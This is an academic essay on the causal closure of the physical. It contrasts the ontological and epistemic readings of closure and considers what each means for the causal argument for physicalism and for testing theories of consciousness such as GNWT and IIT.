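# Epistemic and ontological readings of the causal closure of the physical, and what they mean for testing theories of mind

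## What causal closure is and why it matters to theories of mind

The causal closure of the physical is the claim that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. Philosophers of mind care about it because of cases such as a woman who looks at a ripe tomato, experiences red, and says "I'm seeing red." Light bounces off the tomato into her eyes, cells in the retina respond, signals travel along the optic nerve, and activity spreads through the visual cortex to the regions that prepare speech. Muscles in her chest, throat and tongue then contract, making the air vibrate in the pattern of those words.

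Nobody can yet fill in every step of that chain, but a complete account would explain why she said "red" and not "blue" in terms of light, neurons and muscle. It would not need to add that red looked a certain way to her, and that this is why the next neuron fired. It is then unclear what the experience contributed. "Experience" here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to see red or to be in pain. Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, raises the same puzzle about a person who moves an arm out of a painful position. Nerves carry a signal to the brain, neurons there pass it along chemically, and a signal back down makes the muscles contract, so the explanation is given without any reference to the feeling of pain.

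### The causal argument for physicalism

Ontological closure is the principle read as a claim about the world. On this reading, every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. This does not require every physical event to have a cause, since some quantum events may be random. It does not require determinism either, because a cause can be "sufficient" even if it fixes only the probability of its effect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* points out. Philosophers still dispute the exact wording. The evidence they rely on most comes from physiology, where nobody has found a non-physical force at work in the brain.

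On its own, ontological closure proves nothing about the mind, because it leaves room for non-physical causes that operate alongside the physical ones. The argument from closure to physicalism (the view that everything, experience included, is physical) needs two more premises:

1. Experiences have physical effects.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The physical effects of experiences do not regularly have more than one sufficient cause.
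4. Therefore, experiences are physical.

In the tomato case, the first premise makes the woman's experience of red a cause of her words. The second gives those words a sufficient physical cause, presumably some pattern of neural firing. Under the third, such words cannot routinely have both as separate causes. The only way left to keep both is to say that the experience is the physical cause.

Some effects have two sufficient causes. The survey *Recent Work on Mental Causation* gives the standard example, in which two people fire independently and both bullets strike the victim at the same moment, when either would have killed. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The third premise allows occasional cases of it but excludes a world in which it happens whenever anyone winces or mentions a colour. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer found it hard to believe that God was "such a bad engineer"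 as to make overdetermination this common.

In *Theories of Consciousness*, Papineau argues that conscious states must be physical because they plainly influence behaviour and could not do so otherwise. He explains that this argument did not persuade everyone centuries ago because its closure premise is empirical, and informed scientists did not regard the evidence for it as complete until some way into the twentieth century. Montero observes in *Varieties of Causal Closure* that the same principle also seems to count against a non-physical God who acts on the physical world, and against knowledge of abstract objects if such knowledge requires causal contact with them.

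### What each view of mind gives up

Anyone who denies the conclusion has to reject a premise, and the main positions in the philosophy of mind differ over which one.

The identity theory, on which each kind of experience is a kind of physical state, rejects none of them. Seeing red, for example, might be a certain kind of activity in the visual cortex. If so, the experience is already part of the causal chain that neuroscience describes. Papineau, who holds this view, compares the mental and neuroscientific terms to the names "Judy Garland" and "Frances Gumm", which refer to the same woman. He accepts that there is something it is like to see red, and says that this is what it is like to be in that physical state.

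The view that conscious states are physical faces objections such as Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision there. When she walks out and sees a rose, she seems to learn something new: what red looks like. Jackson concluded that the look of red is not a physical fact. Papineau replies that she has gained a new way of thinking about a physical state she already knew of. Philosophers who find that reply unconvincing have a reason to go back to the causal argument and ask which of its premises might be false.

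Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role rather than its material. Seeing red is, very roughly, the state that red things typically cause and that leads people to pick out ripe fruit and say "red". Neurons fill that role in humans, but something else might fill it in an insect or a robot. Functionalists generally want to keep all three premises, but many find this difficult. Those who identify an experience with whatever physical state fills the role in a given creature can answer as the identity theorist does. Many others say that the experience is distinct from the neural firing that realises it, though nothing over and above that firing, so the woman's words again seem to have two sufficient causes.

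Jaegwon Kim pressed this difficulty, now known as the exclusion problem, for more than two decades. He relied on the principle, which he thought close to trivial, that no event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time unless it is a genuine case of overdetermination. Given closure, the neural firing is the better candidate for the cause, so the experience is excluded. The most popular reply is that the principle holds only for independent causes, like the two bullets, and that an experience is not independent of the firing that realises it. Sydney Shoemaker makes this precise by treating the causal powers of a mental property as a subset of the powers of the physical property that realises it, so that the experience produces its effects through powers that the firing already has.

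Kim's principle may also rule out too much. If lower-level causes always exclude higher-level ones, then biological and chemical causes are excluded too, and only fundamental physical causes have any effects. Philosophers disagree about how damaging this is, but it is at least some reason to doubt the principle rather than doubt that hearts pump blood.

Epiphenomenalism gives up the first premise. It holds that physical events in the brain cause both the experience and the words, but that the experience has no physical effects. The view is consistent with closure but conflicts with much of what people believe about themselves. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) illustrate it with "Zombie Dave", a physical duplicate of the philosopher David Chalmers who has no experiences. Zombie Dave writes the same book about consciousness as Chalmers and exclaims that consciousness is a mystery.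 Likewise, a duplicate of the woman with no experience of red would still look at the tomato and say "I'm seeing red."

Such statements may then have no justification, because the experience played no part in producing them. As Mørch explains, Chalmers has answered that a person's inner judgement about an experience can contain the experience as a part, and so needs no causal link to it. That may help explain how the woman knows what she sees, but it is less help to a scientist across the room, who has only her words as evidence. An epiphenomenalist can still say that the words and the experience occur together because one brain state causes both, just as a drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. But the reliability of her words then depends on a law connecting brain states to experiences, which is what the scientist is trying to discover.

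Interactionist dualism rejects closure. It holds that experiences are non-physical and have physical effects. On this view, the physical causes of the woman's words were not enough by themselves, so some physical event between her retina and her tongue must lack a sufficient physical cause. Physiologists have found no such event, although their knowledge of the brain is far from complete. Some interactionists appeal to quantum mechanics and suggest that consciousness helps determine which of several possible outcomes occurs when a measurement takes place.

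A dualist can also reject the third premise and accept overdetermination, but few do. The laws by which experience causes behaviour would have to match, in every case, the laws by which the brain causes behaviour, and nobody has a good account of why they would.

### A claim about the world and a condition on theories

Kleiner and Hartmann (2021), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, read closure differently, as a condition on theories. A theory of consciousness meets this condition if it implies no change to the physical events that natural science explains, predicts or determines. This is epistemic closure, which is unrelated to the principle of the same name about knowledge and entailment.

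Suppose one theory of mind holds that the way red looks makes certain neurons fire that would not otherwise have fired. A second theory keeps the neuroscientific account of those neurons, whatever it turns out to be, and adds only that some of their activity is, or gives rise to, an experience of red. The first theory violates epistemic closure and the second respects it. A careful reader can tell this from the theories alone, but whether ontological closure is true depends on what happens in brains. If non-physical experiences did make neurons fire, ontological closure would be false, but the second theory would still respect epistemic closure.

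### Theories of consciousness and how researchers test them

Most scientists in the field write something like the second book. A theory of consciousness here means an account of which physical systems or processes have which experiences, whatever the account takes experience to be. It can therefore often be paired with more than one of the views above. For example, an identity theorist and an epiphenomenalist could agree on which brain process goes with seeing red, and disagree only about whether the process is the experience or produces it. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a review that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. Three theories come up often.

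Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely across a network called the workspace, which includes the prefrontal cortex. A sudden amplification called ignition marks this moment, after which the person can use the information to speak and make decisions. On this theory, the woman sees red once the signal from the tomato has entered the workspace.

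Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from features of experience, above all its unity, and derives from them what a physical system must be like to be conscious. It identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, measured by a quantity called phi. Its proponents expect the relevant network to lie mainly towards the back of the cortex.

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if a further state represents it. For example, a visual state that registers red is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of being in it. *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* calls this "meta-representational access".

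To test a theory of this kind, researchers need two sorts of data from the same subject. Suppose they show the woman a red patch so faint that she sees it on some trials and misses it on others. A scanner records her brain activity, and the researchers use the theory to predict her experience from the recording. She also reports whether she saw red, by pressing a button or speaking, and the researchers infer what she experienced from that report. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) formalizes this test, in which a mismatch between the predicted and inferred experiences counts against the theory.

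Researchers have to infer what a subject experiences, because only the subject can observe it. When a theory's prediction doesn't match the inferred experience, either the theory or the inference may be wrong. Researchers normally assume that reports mostly match what subjects experience, at least under the conditions they test. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) concludes that two scientists with the same data can disagree about whether a theory has failed, because they infer different experiences from it.

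For a long time, researchers did not test their theories very rigorously. Cleeremans and his co-authors report, from an earlier analysis of the literature, that only 35% of the relevant experiments were designed in advance to test a theory's predictions. Only 7% tested more than one theory, and 15% challenged a theory rather than supporting it.

The best-known attempt to do better is *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Before the data came in, proponents of GNWT and IIT agreed with neutral researchers on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. The team recorded brain activity in 256 people with three methods. Participants watched for occasional targets among faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The images were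 easy to see, so the participants almost certainly experienced them. GNWT predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was mostly missing. IIT predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the image lasted, but they did not. Some of each theory's other predictions fared better.

These are real setbacks, but the researchers acknowledge that the mathematical or computational core of either theory is hard to test directly, and that they tested proposals about where in the brain that core is at work. A proponent could revise the proposal and keep the core. More importantly, whether the prefrontal cortex becomes active when an image vanishes is a question about a physical event, and a recording can settle it.

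Suppose recordings have settled every disagreement of that kind. Defenders of two rival theories now accept the same account of the woman's brain, from the light that entered her eyes to the muscles that moved her tongue, including which neurons made her say "I'm seeing red". They still disagree about which of those processes has to occur for her to see red. Her words are vibrations in the air, a button press is a movement of a finger, and the scanner's output is a pattern of magnetisation on a disk. These are all physical events, and the two theories don't differ about any of them, so it is unclear how an experiment could help us tell which theory is right.

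## Closure as a fact about what causes what

Jaegwon Kim wrote that ontological closure "seems minimally required of any serious form of physicalism". Garcia reports in *Closing in on Causal Closure* (2014) that David Papineau calls it "the crucial premise" in the argument behind physicalism's rise in the twentieth century. Neither settled on one wording. Gibb lists nine wordings from the literature in *The Causal Closure Principle*, and Kim or Papineau contributed to five of them. Some of the nine sound alike but differ in whether they allow a non-physical mind to move a body.

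### The main wordings

On Kim's strictest version of closure, tracing the causes and effects of any physical event "will never take you outside the physical domain". *The Causal Closure of What?* (Gabbani, 2013) quotes this version alongside its rivals. On this version, when the woman looking at the tomato says "I'm seeing red", every cause of her words is physical, and so is every effect of the firing in her visual cortex. The claim about effects rules out epiphenomenalism, which treats her experience as a non-physical effect of the firing. Montero points out that the causal argument for physicalism doesn't need the claim about effects, and she separates out a one-way principle that physical effects have only physical causes.

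Her weaker version is that "every physical phenomenon that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause". A soul could then help cause the woman's words, as long as her neurons were sufficient by themselves. The principle also doesn't apply to events with no sufficient cause, and the Big Bang might be one. This leaves a small gap, because if some bodily movement had only partial causes, a non-physical mind could be one of them.

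In 1990, Papineau stated the "completeness of physics" as the thesis that physical events are "determined (or have their chances determined) entirely by prior physical events" according to physical laws. The parenthesis covers quantum events such as radioactive decay. Taken literally, this wording rules out a first physical event, a problem Papineau's later versions avoid by referring to physical effects. In 2005, Montero and Papineau defended the completeness of the non-mental, which drops the word "physical" and holds that any effect identifiable in non-mental terms, such as a neuron's firing, is fully determined by antecedents that are also identifiable in non-mental terms.

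| Wording | A non-physical cause alongside a sufficient physical one | A physical event with no cause |
|---|---|---|
| Kim (1996): tracing causes and effects never leads outside the physical | Excluded | Allowed |
| Montero's strong form: physical effects have only physical causes | Excluded | Allowed |
| Montero's weaker form: whatever has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical one | Allowed | Allowed |
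| Papineau (1990): prior physical events and laws fix all physical events or their chances | Allowed | Excluded, if taken literally |
| Montero and Papineau (2005): the non-mental is complete | Allowed | Allowed |

Only the wordings that allow double causation need the causal argument's third premise, the one about overdetermination.

### The evidence from physiology

Papineau rests his case mainly on physiology. The discovery of DNA and advances in neurophysiology made it hard to keep believing in special vital or mental forces, whose effects should have shown up somewhere if they existed. He concludes that, by normal inductive standards, closure has been "fully established by over a century of empirical research". He also draws support from the history of physics. Forces that once looked special have turned out to reduce to a few basic ones, so he thinks mental forces probably will too.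 Garcia objects that philosophers and scientists still dispute how far such reductions have succeeded, and that anyone who expects mental forces to follow the pattern is already assuming they are not basic.

Physiologists have studied the bodily causes of bodily movements a piece at a time. Garcia contrasts this with astronomy. Physicists know little about deep space, but they have laws secure enough to apply there, whereas neuroscientists have no principles secure enough to extend to the parts of the brain they don't understand. Buhler (2020), in *No Good Arguments for Causal Closure*, goes further and argues that the inductive arguments contain either a sampling error or a non sequitur, unless their conclusions are too weak to exclude non-physical causes.

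Montero asked when a failure to find something counts as evidence that it isn't there. People reject ghosts partly because they know what causes bumps in the night. But someone who walks through an alley only by day has no evidence against a cat sleeping there at night, and physiologists who study only bodily causes may likewise have no evidence against mental ones. She concluded that the argument from physiology falls somewhat short. Two years later she and Papineau defended it, on the grounds that one would expect mental causes "to turn up under physiological investigation".

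That expectation seems reasonable for one kind of mental cause, an experience that makes a neuron fire when it would otherwise have stayed silent. The neuron would fire without enough input from its neighbours, and an electrode could in principle record this. So physiologists have been looking in the right place for such a cause, though they have looked at only a small fraction of the brain's neurons.

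### Conservation of energy

An older argument, going back to Leibniz, appeals to the conservation of energy. If a non-physical mind made a neuron fire, energy would seem to come from nowhere. *Modern Physics and the Energy Conservation Objection to Mind-Body Dualism* quotes Jerry Fodor, who thought this was the chief drawback of dualism. Papineau himself admits that conservation is not enough to establish closure, because it requires the basic forces to conserve energy, which a mental force could do too.

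Pitts (2019), in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, argues that philosophers have overlooked two features of the physics. One is that conservation is local: the energy in a region changes only by the amount that flows across the region's boundary. If *E* is the energy inside and *F* is the net rate at which energy flows out, then

d*E*/d*t* = −*F*.

Conservation of energy holds for each region separately, so a failure inside one skull would not affect conservation anywhere else. It also depends on a symmetry, namely that the laws stay the same over time. A mind that acted on a brain at some moments and not at others would break that symmetry there, and the energy equation would need an extra term for whatever the mind added. Anyone who insists that this term must be zero, because energy never appears from nowhere, is assuming that minds do not act on brains. The objection from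 conservation therefore "suffers from circular reasoning", as Closer to Truth's *Pitts's Interactionist Dualism* puts it.

*Interactionism, energy conservation, and the violation of physical laws* agrees that conservation cannot refute interactionism, but argues that the view does imply departures from the laws of physics, most plausibly in the electromagnetic interactions between particles. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, find that several attempts to make dualism consistent with conservation all fail. Pitts (2019), in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*, also raises a new objection based on general relativity. Interactionists should probably accept that energy is not quite constant in a working brain. Whether it is constant there has to be measured, because the general success of conservation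 laws elsewhere does not settle the question.

### Whether known physics leaves any room

In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, the physicist Carroll (2021) offers an argument that doesn't depend on searches of the brain. It starts from the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. Given a complete description of a system's quantum state, the theory's equation fixes how that state will evolve, apart from the element of chance in measurement.

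The most precise tests of the theory are particle-scattering experiments in colliders. Physicists have found it accurate for energy transfers of up to 10¹¹ electron volts, while the chemical reactions in living things involve less than 10². For something new to act in the brain, physicists would have to be wrong about the theory's range by a factor of more than a billion. Undiscovered particles and forces may well exist, but physicists would already have detected any that affected ordinary matter strongly enough to influence a neuron. Extra mental properties would also show up in experiments. If an electron could be either "happy" or "sad", in Carroll's example, electrons would scatter at different rates from those physicists observe.

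The weak point is that colliders test a few particles at a time, and a brain contains about 10²⁷. Carroll grants that existing data do not exclude laws that take effect only in large and complex arrangements of matter. He thinks such laws are very unlikely, because in quantum field theory a field's behaviour at a point depends only on the fields at that point. An electron should therefore behave the same way in a brain as in a rock. Particles in a brain are also sparse by the standards of particle physics. If a brain is divided into cubes as wide as the electron's Compton wavelength (about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres), there is less than one particle for every 100,000 cubes.

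This seems to me the best evidence for closure, but it is an extrapolation.

Nobody has calculated what the Core Theory predicts for even one neuron and compared the answer with a recording. In *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, Simpson (2024) replies to Carroll that mental properties need not change the known laws if they belong to the cosmos as a whole and explain why it is orderly. That would leave Carroll's conclusion about neurons unchanged.

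### Whether closure keeps mental causes out

Even if the evidence is good, it may support the wrong principle. Lowe (2000), in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, argues that physicalists struggle to word closure with the right strength. If closure rules out all non-physical causes, the premise about overdetermination is unnecessary, and a dualist can complain that the principle simply denies dualism. A weaker version may allow non-physical causes.

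The complaint about the strong version is not decisive. Papineau's physiological evidence, as far as it goes, is evidence that no non-physical causes exist, and a dualist can't dismiss a well-supported premise merely because it conflicts with dualism. Weaker versions have a more serious problem. Suppose that firing in the woman's visual cortex causes a non-physical experience of red, and that the experience then causes the firing that moves her tongue. The earlier firing is a sufficient physical cause of her words, because it causes them through the experience. Dualism can therefore be true even if every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause and nothing has two independent causes.

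Montero blocks this case by requiring the sufficient cause to be "physical through and through", with no non-physical link in the chain. Another option, close to one of Kim's wordings, is to require a sufficient physical cause at every time at which the event has any cause. Lowe doubts that anyone has evidence for a principle this strong. Suppose physiologists find a sufficient cause of a movement 100 milliseconds beforehand, and a mental event occurs 90 milliseconds beforehand. The principle would require another sufficient physical cause at 90 milliseconds, and at every moment in between, even though no one has looked for one. This principle also fails to exclude an experience that occurs at the same instant as the firing that causes it.

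Carroll's physics supplies some of the missing evidence, because the Core Theory's equation applies at every moment. But it can't exclude the simultaneous experience. Carroll observes that if a physical state inevitably leads to a mental state, which inevitably leads to some behaviour, the chain is equivalent, for physics, to one that runs directly from the physical state to the behaviour. He sees this as a reason to leave out the mental link, but Lowe could just as well say that it allows the link. Physicists have evidence for physical determination, in which earlier physical states and laws fix later physical states or their probabilities. That is compatible with a non-physical link, provided the link never varies independently of the physical state.

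Garcia argues that the causal argument needs a "stringently pure" closure principle to exclude such links: every physical effect has a direct physical cause that produces it entirely through its physical properties. He doesn't think the evidence supports a principle this strong.

Gibb questions whether physical effects always have sufficient causes. Suppose a rock is flying towards a vase, with a barrier in the way. Someone presses a button that blows up the barrier, and the rock breaks the vase. On theories in which a cause must pass on energy or exercise a power, the button press did not cause the breaking, because it only removed an obstacle, and a missing barrier has no energy to pass on. Yet the vase would have survived without the button press, so on these theories the causes of the breaking were not sufficient for it, even together.

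Gibb then gives a mental event the role of the button. One neuron in Fred's brain makes a second neuron fire, which makes his hand move. His desire to keep still would have stopped the second neuron, but a stronger desire to move, brought on by pins and needles, prevents it from doing so. The stronger desire matters to whether the hand moves without being a cause of the movement. It could therefore be non-physical even if every cause of the movement is physical. Gibb holds that a desire can prevent one event without having the power to cause another. This is a reply to the objection that a desire able to stop a neuron must have physical effects of its own, such as Fred's body keeping still.

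Her argument depends on a disputed theory of causation. If a cause is anything its effect depends on, the button press is a cause. The example also doesn't refute Papineau's 1990 wording, which refers to prior physical events rather than causes, because pressing a button is a physical event. That wording excludes Fred's non-physical desires, since his neurons would have behaved differently if his desires had been different.

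### Whether the evidence undermines itself

Swinburne (2019) argues in *The Implausibility of the Causal Closure of the Physical* that nobody could be justified in believing closure, whatever experiments find. He means the strong claim that only physical events cause physical events, and he counts an event as physical if no one person has privileged access to it. Scientists rely on memory and testimony, and they trust both because they assume that a mental event caused a physical one. They trust a memory because they assume a past experience left a trace in the brain, and a colleague's report because they assume an intention to report moved the colleague's lips.

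Swinburne applies this to the experiments that Benjamin Libet began in the 1980s. Libet's subjects moved a hand whenever they chose and used a fast clock to report when they had formed the intention. Scalp electrodes detected electrical activity building up about 550 milliseconds before the muscles became active. After a correction to the reported time, the intention came only 150 milliseconds before the muscles became active. Many neuroscientists concluded that the intention has no effect. Swinburne replies that the early activity may cause the movement by way of the intention. He adds that the timing of the intention depends on the subjects' reports, which are evidence only if their intentions affected what they said.

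He considers a possible solution, that testimony might be only words that the reported event caused through someone's eyes and brain, with no experience in the causal chain. He accepts that this could preserve the evidence about physical events. But he thinks it would not preserve the belief that a theory predicts those events, because that belief requires scientists to trust one another to have consciously seen that a calculation is correct.

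This last step is doubtful. People trust a pocket calculator without supposing that it sees anything, because its circuits reliably produce the right sums, and a physicist's brain could deserve trust for the same reason. The argument also has little force against identity theorists, who agree that experiences cause words, though it has more against epiphenomenalists.

Von Wachter (2019), in *The Principle of the Causal Openness of the Physical*, objects that the causal argument must assume that a physical event can occur only if earlier physical events necessitate it. He thinks earlier events never necessitate later ones, because something could always counteract them. Esfeld, in *The Principle of Causal Completeness*, replies that Kim and Papineau claim only that any physical event with a cause does have a complete physical cause. Esfeld seems right about what the argument needs. Its conclusion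 is about the experiences people actually have, so it is enough that nothing non-physical in fact intervenes.

Esfeld also holds that the laws of nature show that closure is true. Von Wachter responded by distinguishing those laws from the equations that physicists derive from them, as Herzberg and von Wachter (2019) note in *Causality, Free Will, and Divine Action*. The distinction matters if the equations describe only what a system does when nothing else acts on it, because they then leave open whether anything else acts on it.

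### What "physical" means

The philosopher Carl Hempel posed a dilemma about the word "physical". If it covers only what today's physics describes, closure is probably false, since physicists may discover a new particle that has effects. If it covers whatever a finished physics will describe, nobody knows what closure claims. A finished physics might even include experiences among its basic ingredients. Montero mentions the physicist Eugene Wigner's hypothesis that consciousness makes quantum states collapse. If physicists adopted it, consciousness would be part of physics, and a dualist could accept that physics is complete. She therefore rejects inferring closure from the completeness of physical explanation, an inference that Kim and Frank Jackson both encourage.

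The usual solution is to define the physical by what it excludes. Papineau argues that we needn't know exactly what a complete physics would include if we know what it would leave out. On this approach, something is physical if it is not mental at the most basic level. An experience can still count as physical if it consists entirely of non-mental parts, much as a tomato consists of atoms that are not tomatoes. This is why Montero and Papineau refer to the non-mental in their 2005 wording.

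Carl Gillett and Gene Witmer object that physiology faces the same dilemma, since current physiology is incomplete and a future version might include mental forces. Montero answers that the argument requires only that physiologists' work so far gives good reason to think there are no fundamentally mental forces. They need not have found the sufficient cause of every movement.

### Gabbani's charge of circularity

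Gabbani doubts that physicalists treat closure as a claim that evidence could overturn. People constantly explain actions by conscious intentions, and nobody can yet restate all those explanations in terms of physics. He argues that if closure were an ordinary hypothesis, such cases would at least count as apparent exceptions. Physicalists instead use closure to judge the explanations, and conclude that an intention is either a physical cause or not a cause.

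Gabbani extends the charge to the search for mental forces. If physiologists found one, he presumes, even those who define the physical as the non-mental would call it a new kind of physical cause, because science would have incorporated it. And since an undetected mental cause would count as absent, closure would be true by definition and could not serve as an empirical premise.

The charge works against anyone who defines the physical as whatever physics studies. It is less convincing against Montero, who says that physics could come to include fundamentally mental properties, and that the non-mental world might then not be closed. If the physical is defined as the non-mental, as she proposes, physiologists could discover that closure is false, so the fact that they haven't is some evidence for it.

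Gabbani also argues that physiologists were looking for the wrong thing, because a mental cause need not be an extra force on neurons. But he holds that history would have gone differently without mental causation, and that some books would not have been written and some wars would not have been fought. Writing a book involves moving one's hands, and hands move because neurons fire. If the neurons would have fired differently without mental causation, physiologists have something to look for, unless the physical state already guarantees the mental cause, as in Lowe's simultaneous case.

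A physicalist can also object to the causal argument. According to *Explaining Causal Closure*, if closure holds only because everything is physical, it can't show what is wrong with dualism. The paper compares this to an argument about baseball. The Kansas City Royals did not win the 2003 World Series, so no event has ever had the 2003 champion Royals as a cause. One could use this "closure" principle to argue that the Royals didn't win, but the argument would be absurd, because if they had won, the champion Royals would have had plenty of effects. Likewise, if there had been non-physical minds, closure might well have been false.

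Nobody could learn the baseball principle without first learning who won. The causal argument is in the same position only if nobody can find evidence for closure without first assuming that experiences are physical. A recording in which a neuron fires just as its inputs predict is at least some evidence that doesn't depend on this assumption, because a dualist can accept it too.

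## Closure as a limit on what a theory may say

Kim wrote in his 1996 textbook that tracing causes never leads outside the physical domain. On the same page, he also described closure in terms of explanation, writing that to explain a physical event "we never need to go outside of the physical realm". Frank Jackson similarly held that the physical sciences, or "some natural extension of them", can in principle completely explain every bodily movement, as far as quantum indeterminism allows.

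These remarks concern what scientists could write down about the woman and her tomato, not what caused her to speak. Someone could accept that every cause in her brain is physical and still doubt that physicists could ever explain why she said "red". *The Metaphysics of Emergence* (2005) compares two wordings of closure. On the first, prior physical events and laws alone fix the objective probability of every physical event. On the second, any physical event that has an explanation has a complete one "couched entirely in physical vocabulary". The paper adopts the first because any physicalist should be able to accept it, while some physicalists reject the second.

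There are ordinary reasons to reject the claim that the concepts of physics are enough to explain everything. A geologist may explain a landslide by saying that rain soaked a layer of clay, and it is far from obvious that a physicist could restate this in terms of particles without losing the explanation. Gabbani cites Tim Crane, who for this reason separates that claim from the much weaker one that physics gives a complete account of what causes physical events. A supporter of closure can avoid the stronger claim by letting all the natural sciences explain events, each in its own terms. Jackson's phrase "the physical sciences" already suggests this approach.

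### Physical theories within their own domain

In *Without Reductionism*, Margitay defends a more modest claim, that physical theories are complete within the domain they are meant to cover. Given the present state of a system in that domain, the laws and their inputs determine all its later physical properties, either exactly or as probabilities. Newtonian mechanics determines where the balls on a billiard table will roll and how fast, but not what colour they are. Margitay calls the claim "semi-empirical" because it describes how scientists and engineers calculate.

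Getting from the modest claim to ontological closure requires three more claims: that the laws of physics express causal relations, that all their inputs are physical, and that they apply everywhere. Each is open to doubt. For example, it isn't clear that the gas laws describe causes. Newtonian mechanics doesn't limit the kinds of force there are, so a mental force could in principle be one of its inputs. Margitay thinks we are entitled only to the modest claim.

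Even the modest claim limits what other theories can add. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, held that both the laws of physics and a set of "operational principles" control a watch. The operational principles define how the watch works and settle what physics leaves open. Margitay replies that physics can determine how fast the Earth rotates, and that the rotation of a watch's hands is the same kind of quantity. If physics already fixes the hands' rotation, an operational principle that also fixed it would be redundant or would conflict with physics. Polanyi can still hold that his principles determine what the hands are for, so a theory of watches may add a purpose to the physicist's account, but it may not add any movement.

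This reasoning works for a watch because nobody supposes that a watch has non-physical inputs. Dualists and physicalists disagree about whether a brain has them, so the same reasoning can't be assumed to work for minds. Margitay's modest claim is compatible with either view.

### Kleiner and Hartmann's definition

Kleiner and Hartmann turn this limit, that a theory may not change the physical account, into a property that a theory of consciousness can have or lack. They define this property by comparing two sets.

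The first set, P_T, contains descriptions of the physical events to which a theory T is committed. If T is right, these events happen. In the case of the woman with the tomato, P_T for the workspace theory (GNWT) might include descriptions of a signal arriving in her visual cortex, activity spreading to her prefrontal cortex, and her tongue moving. The second set, P_P, contains descriptions of the physical events that natural science "explains, predicts or determines". Natural science here includes biology, chemistry and neuroscience as well as physics. The descriptions in P_P can be probabilistic.

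The theory obeys epistemic closure if and only if there is a one-to-one map

ι: P_T → P_P

that takes each description in P_T to a description of the same event in P_P. "One-to-one" means that the map never takes two members of P_T to the same member of P_P. The vocabulary on the two sides may differ, so that a proponent of GNWT writes "ignition" where a physiologist lists firing rates. The content may not.

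Without the requirement of sameness of content, the formula would exclude almost nothing, because a one-to-one map exists whenever P_P is large enough, even if it pairs a firing neuron with a falling leaf. Kleiner and Hartmann state the requirement in words and rely on it later, but they don't include it in the formula.

Under this requirement, a theory can leave things out, as GNWT leaves out the woman's liver. But it can't include a physical event that is missing from P_P or alter one that is there. Suppose neuroscientists give a neuron a 30% chance of firing, and a theorist raises it to 60% because the woman is seeing red. The two descriptions then differ in content, so the map fails.

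Identity theories are a slightly awkward case because they hold that a certain pattern of neural firing *is* the experience of red, which sounds like an addition to the description of a physical event. Kleiner and Hartmann still count them as obeying closure. This seems right, because neurons fire no differently if such a theory is true, and a definition that excluded identity theories would exclude nearly every physicalist theory. But then "this firing is an experience" can't count as part of the physical description.

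Nobody can write out P_P, because much of it is unknown, some of it may be unknowable, and it will change as science does. Kleiner and Hartmann therefore treat it as a variable, whose value doesn't matter as long as the theory stands in the right relation to it. A contract for wheat can similarly set the price at the market price on the day of delivery, so that both parties know what they have agreed to without knowing the figure.

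This freedom needs a limit that Kleiner and Hartmann don't spell out. As an example of a theory that modifies the scientific account, they mention one by David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen, in which consciousness plays a part in the collapse of quantum states. But if that theory is true and physicists eventually adopt it, as they might have adopted Wigner's hypothesis, natural science will include those collapses, and the theory will satisfy epistemic closure. Any true theory could satisfy closure in this way, however much influence it attributed to experience. To exclude such theories, the definition must take P_P to mean what natural science would contain without the theory under examination.

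### An earlier definition, in terms of trajectories

Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, had already defined closure for theories in a different way. A physical theory, such as quantum mechanics or a model of a neural network, allows some histories of a system and excludes others. Kleiner calls these histories trajectories, and the ones that the laws allow are the theory's solutions. A model of consciousness has trajectories too, but each of them pairs the changing physical state with the changing experience of every conscious subject. Removing the experiences leaves a set of purely physical histories. If D_M is that set and D_P is the set of solutions of the underlying physical theory, the model describes the physical as closed if and only if

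D_M = D_P.

A simple way to satisfy this equation is to take any solution of the physical theory, in which the brain passes through states *p*(*t*), and choose a function *f* that assigns an experience to each physical state. The model's trajectories are then the pairs (*f*(*p*(*t*)), *p*(*t*)). The equation holds for any *f* because the physical half of each pair comes unchanged from the physical theory.

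Integrated information theory (IIT) has roughly this form. Its algorithm takes a physical system and the laws by which it changes, and computes which parts of the system are conscious, what they are conscious of, and to what degree. Kleiner concludes that IIT leaves the system's physical evolution unchanged.

A model by Kobi Kremnizer and André Ranchin, built on an early version of IIT, adds terms to the quantum equation of motion. The size of these terms depends on Φ, the measure of integrated information, and they vanish when Φ is zero. A system with a high Φ therefore evolves differently from what standard quantum mechanics predicts, and D_M no longer equals D_P.

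The 2019 definition refers to one physical theory. Kleiner himself notes that most physicists are prepared to change the known laws for reasons unrelated to minds, such as dark matter or quantum gravity. After such a change, one would have to ask the question again relative to the new theory. Treating P_P as a variable avoids this.

The two definitions also differ in scope. The 2019 definition covers every history that the laws allow, whereas P_T, in the later one, contains only events that occur in the actual world. A theory might say that pain overrides the neurons in the motor cortex, but only at an intensity that no creature ever reaches. This theory fails the 2019 test because its laws allow histories that physics excludes. Read literally, the later definition permits the theory, because none of those histories ever happens.

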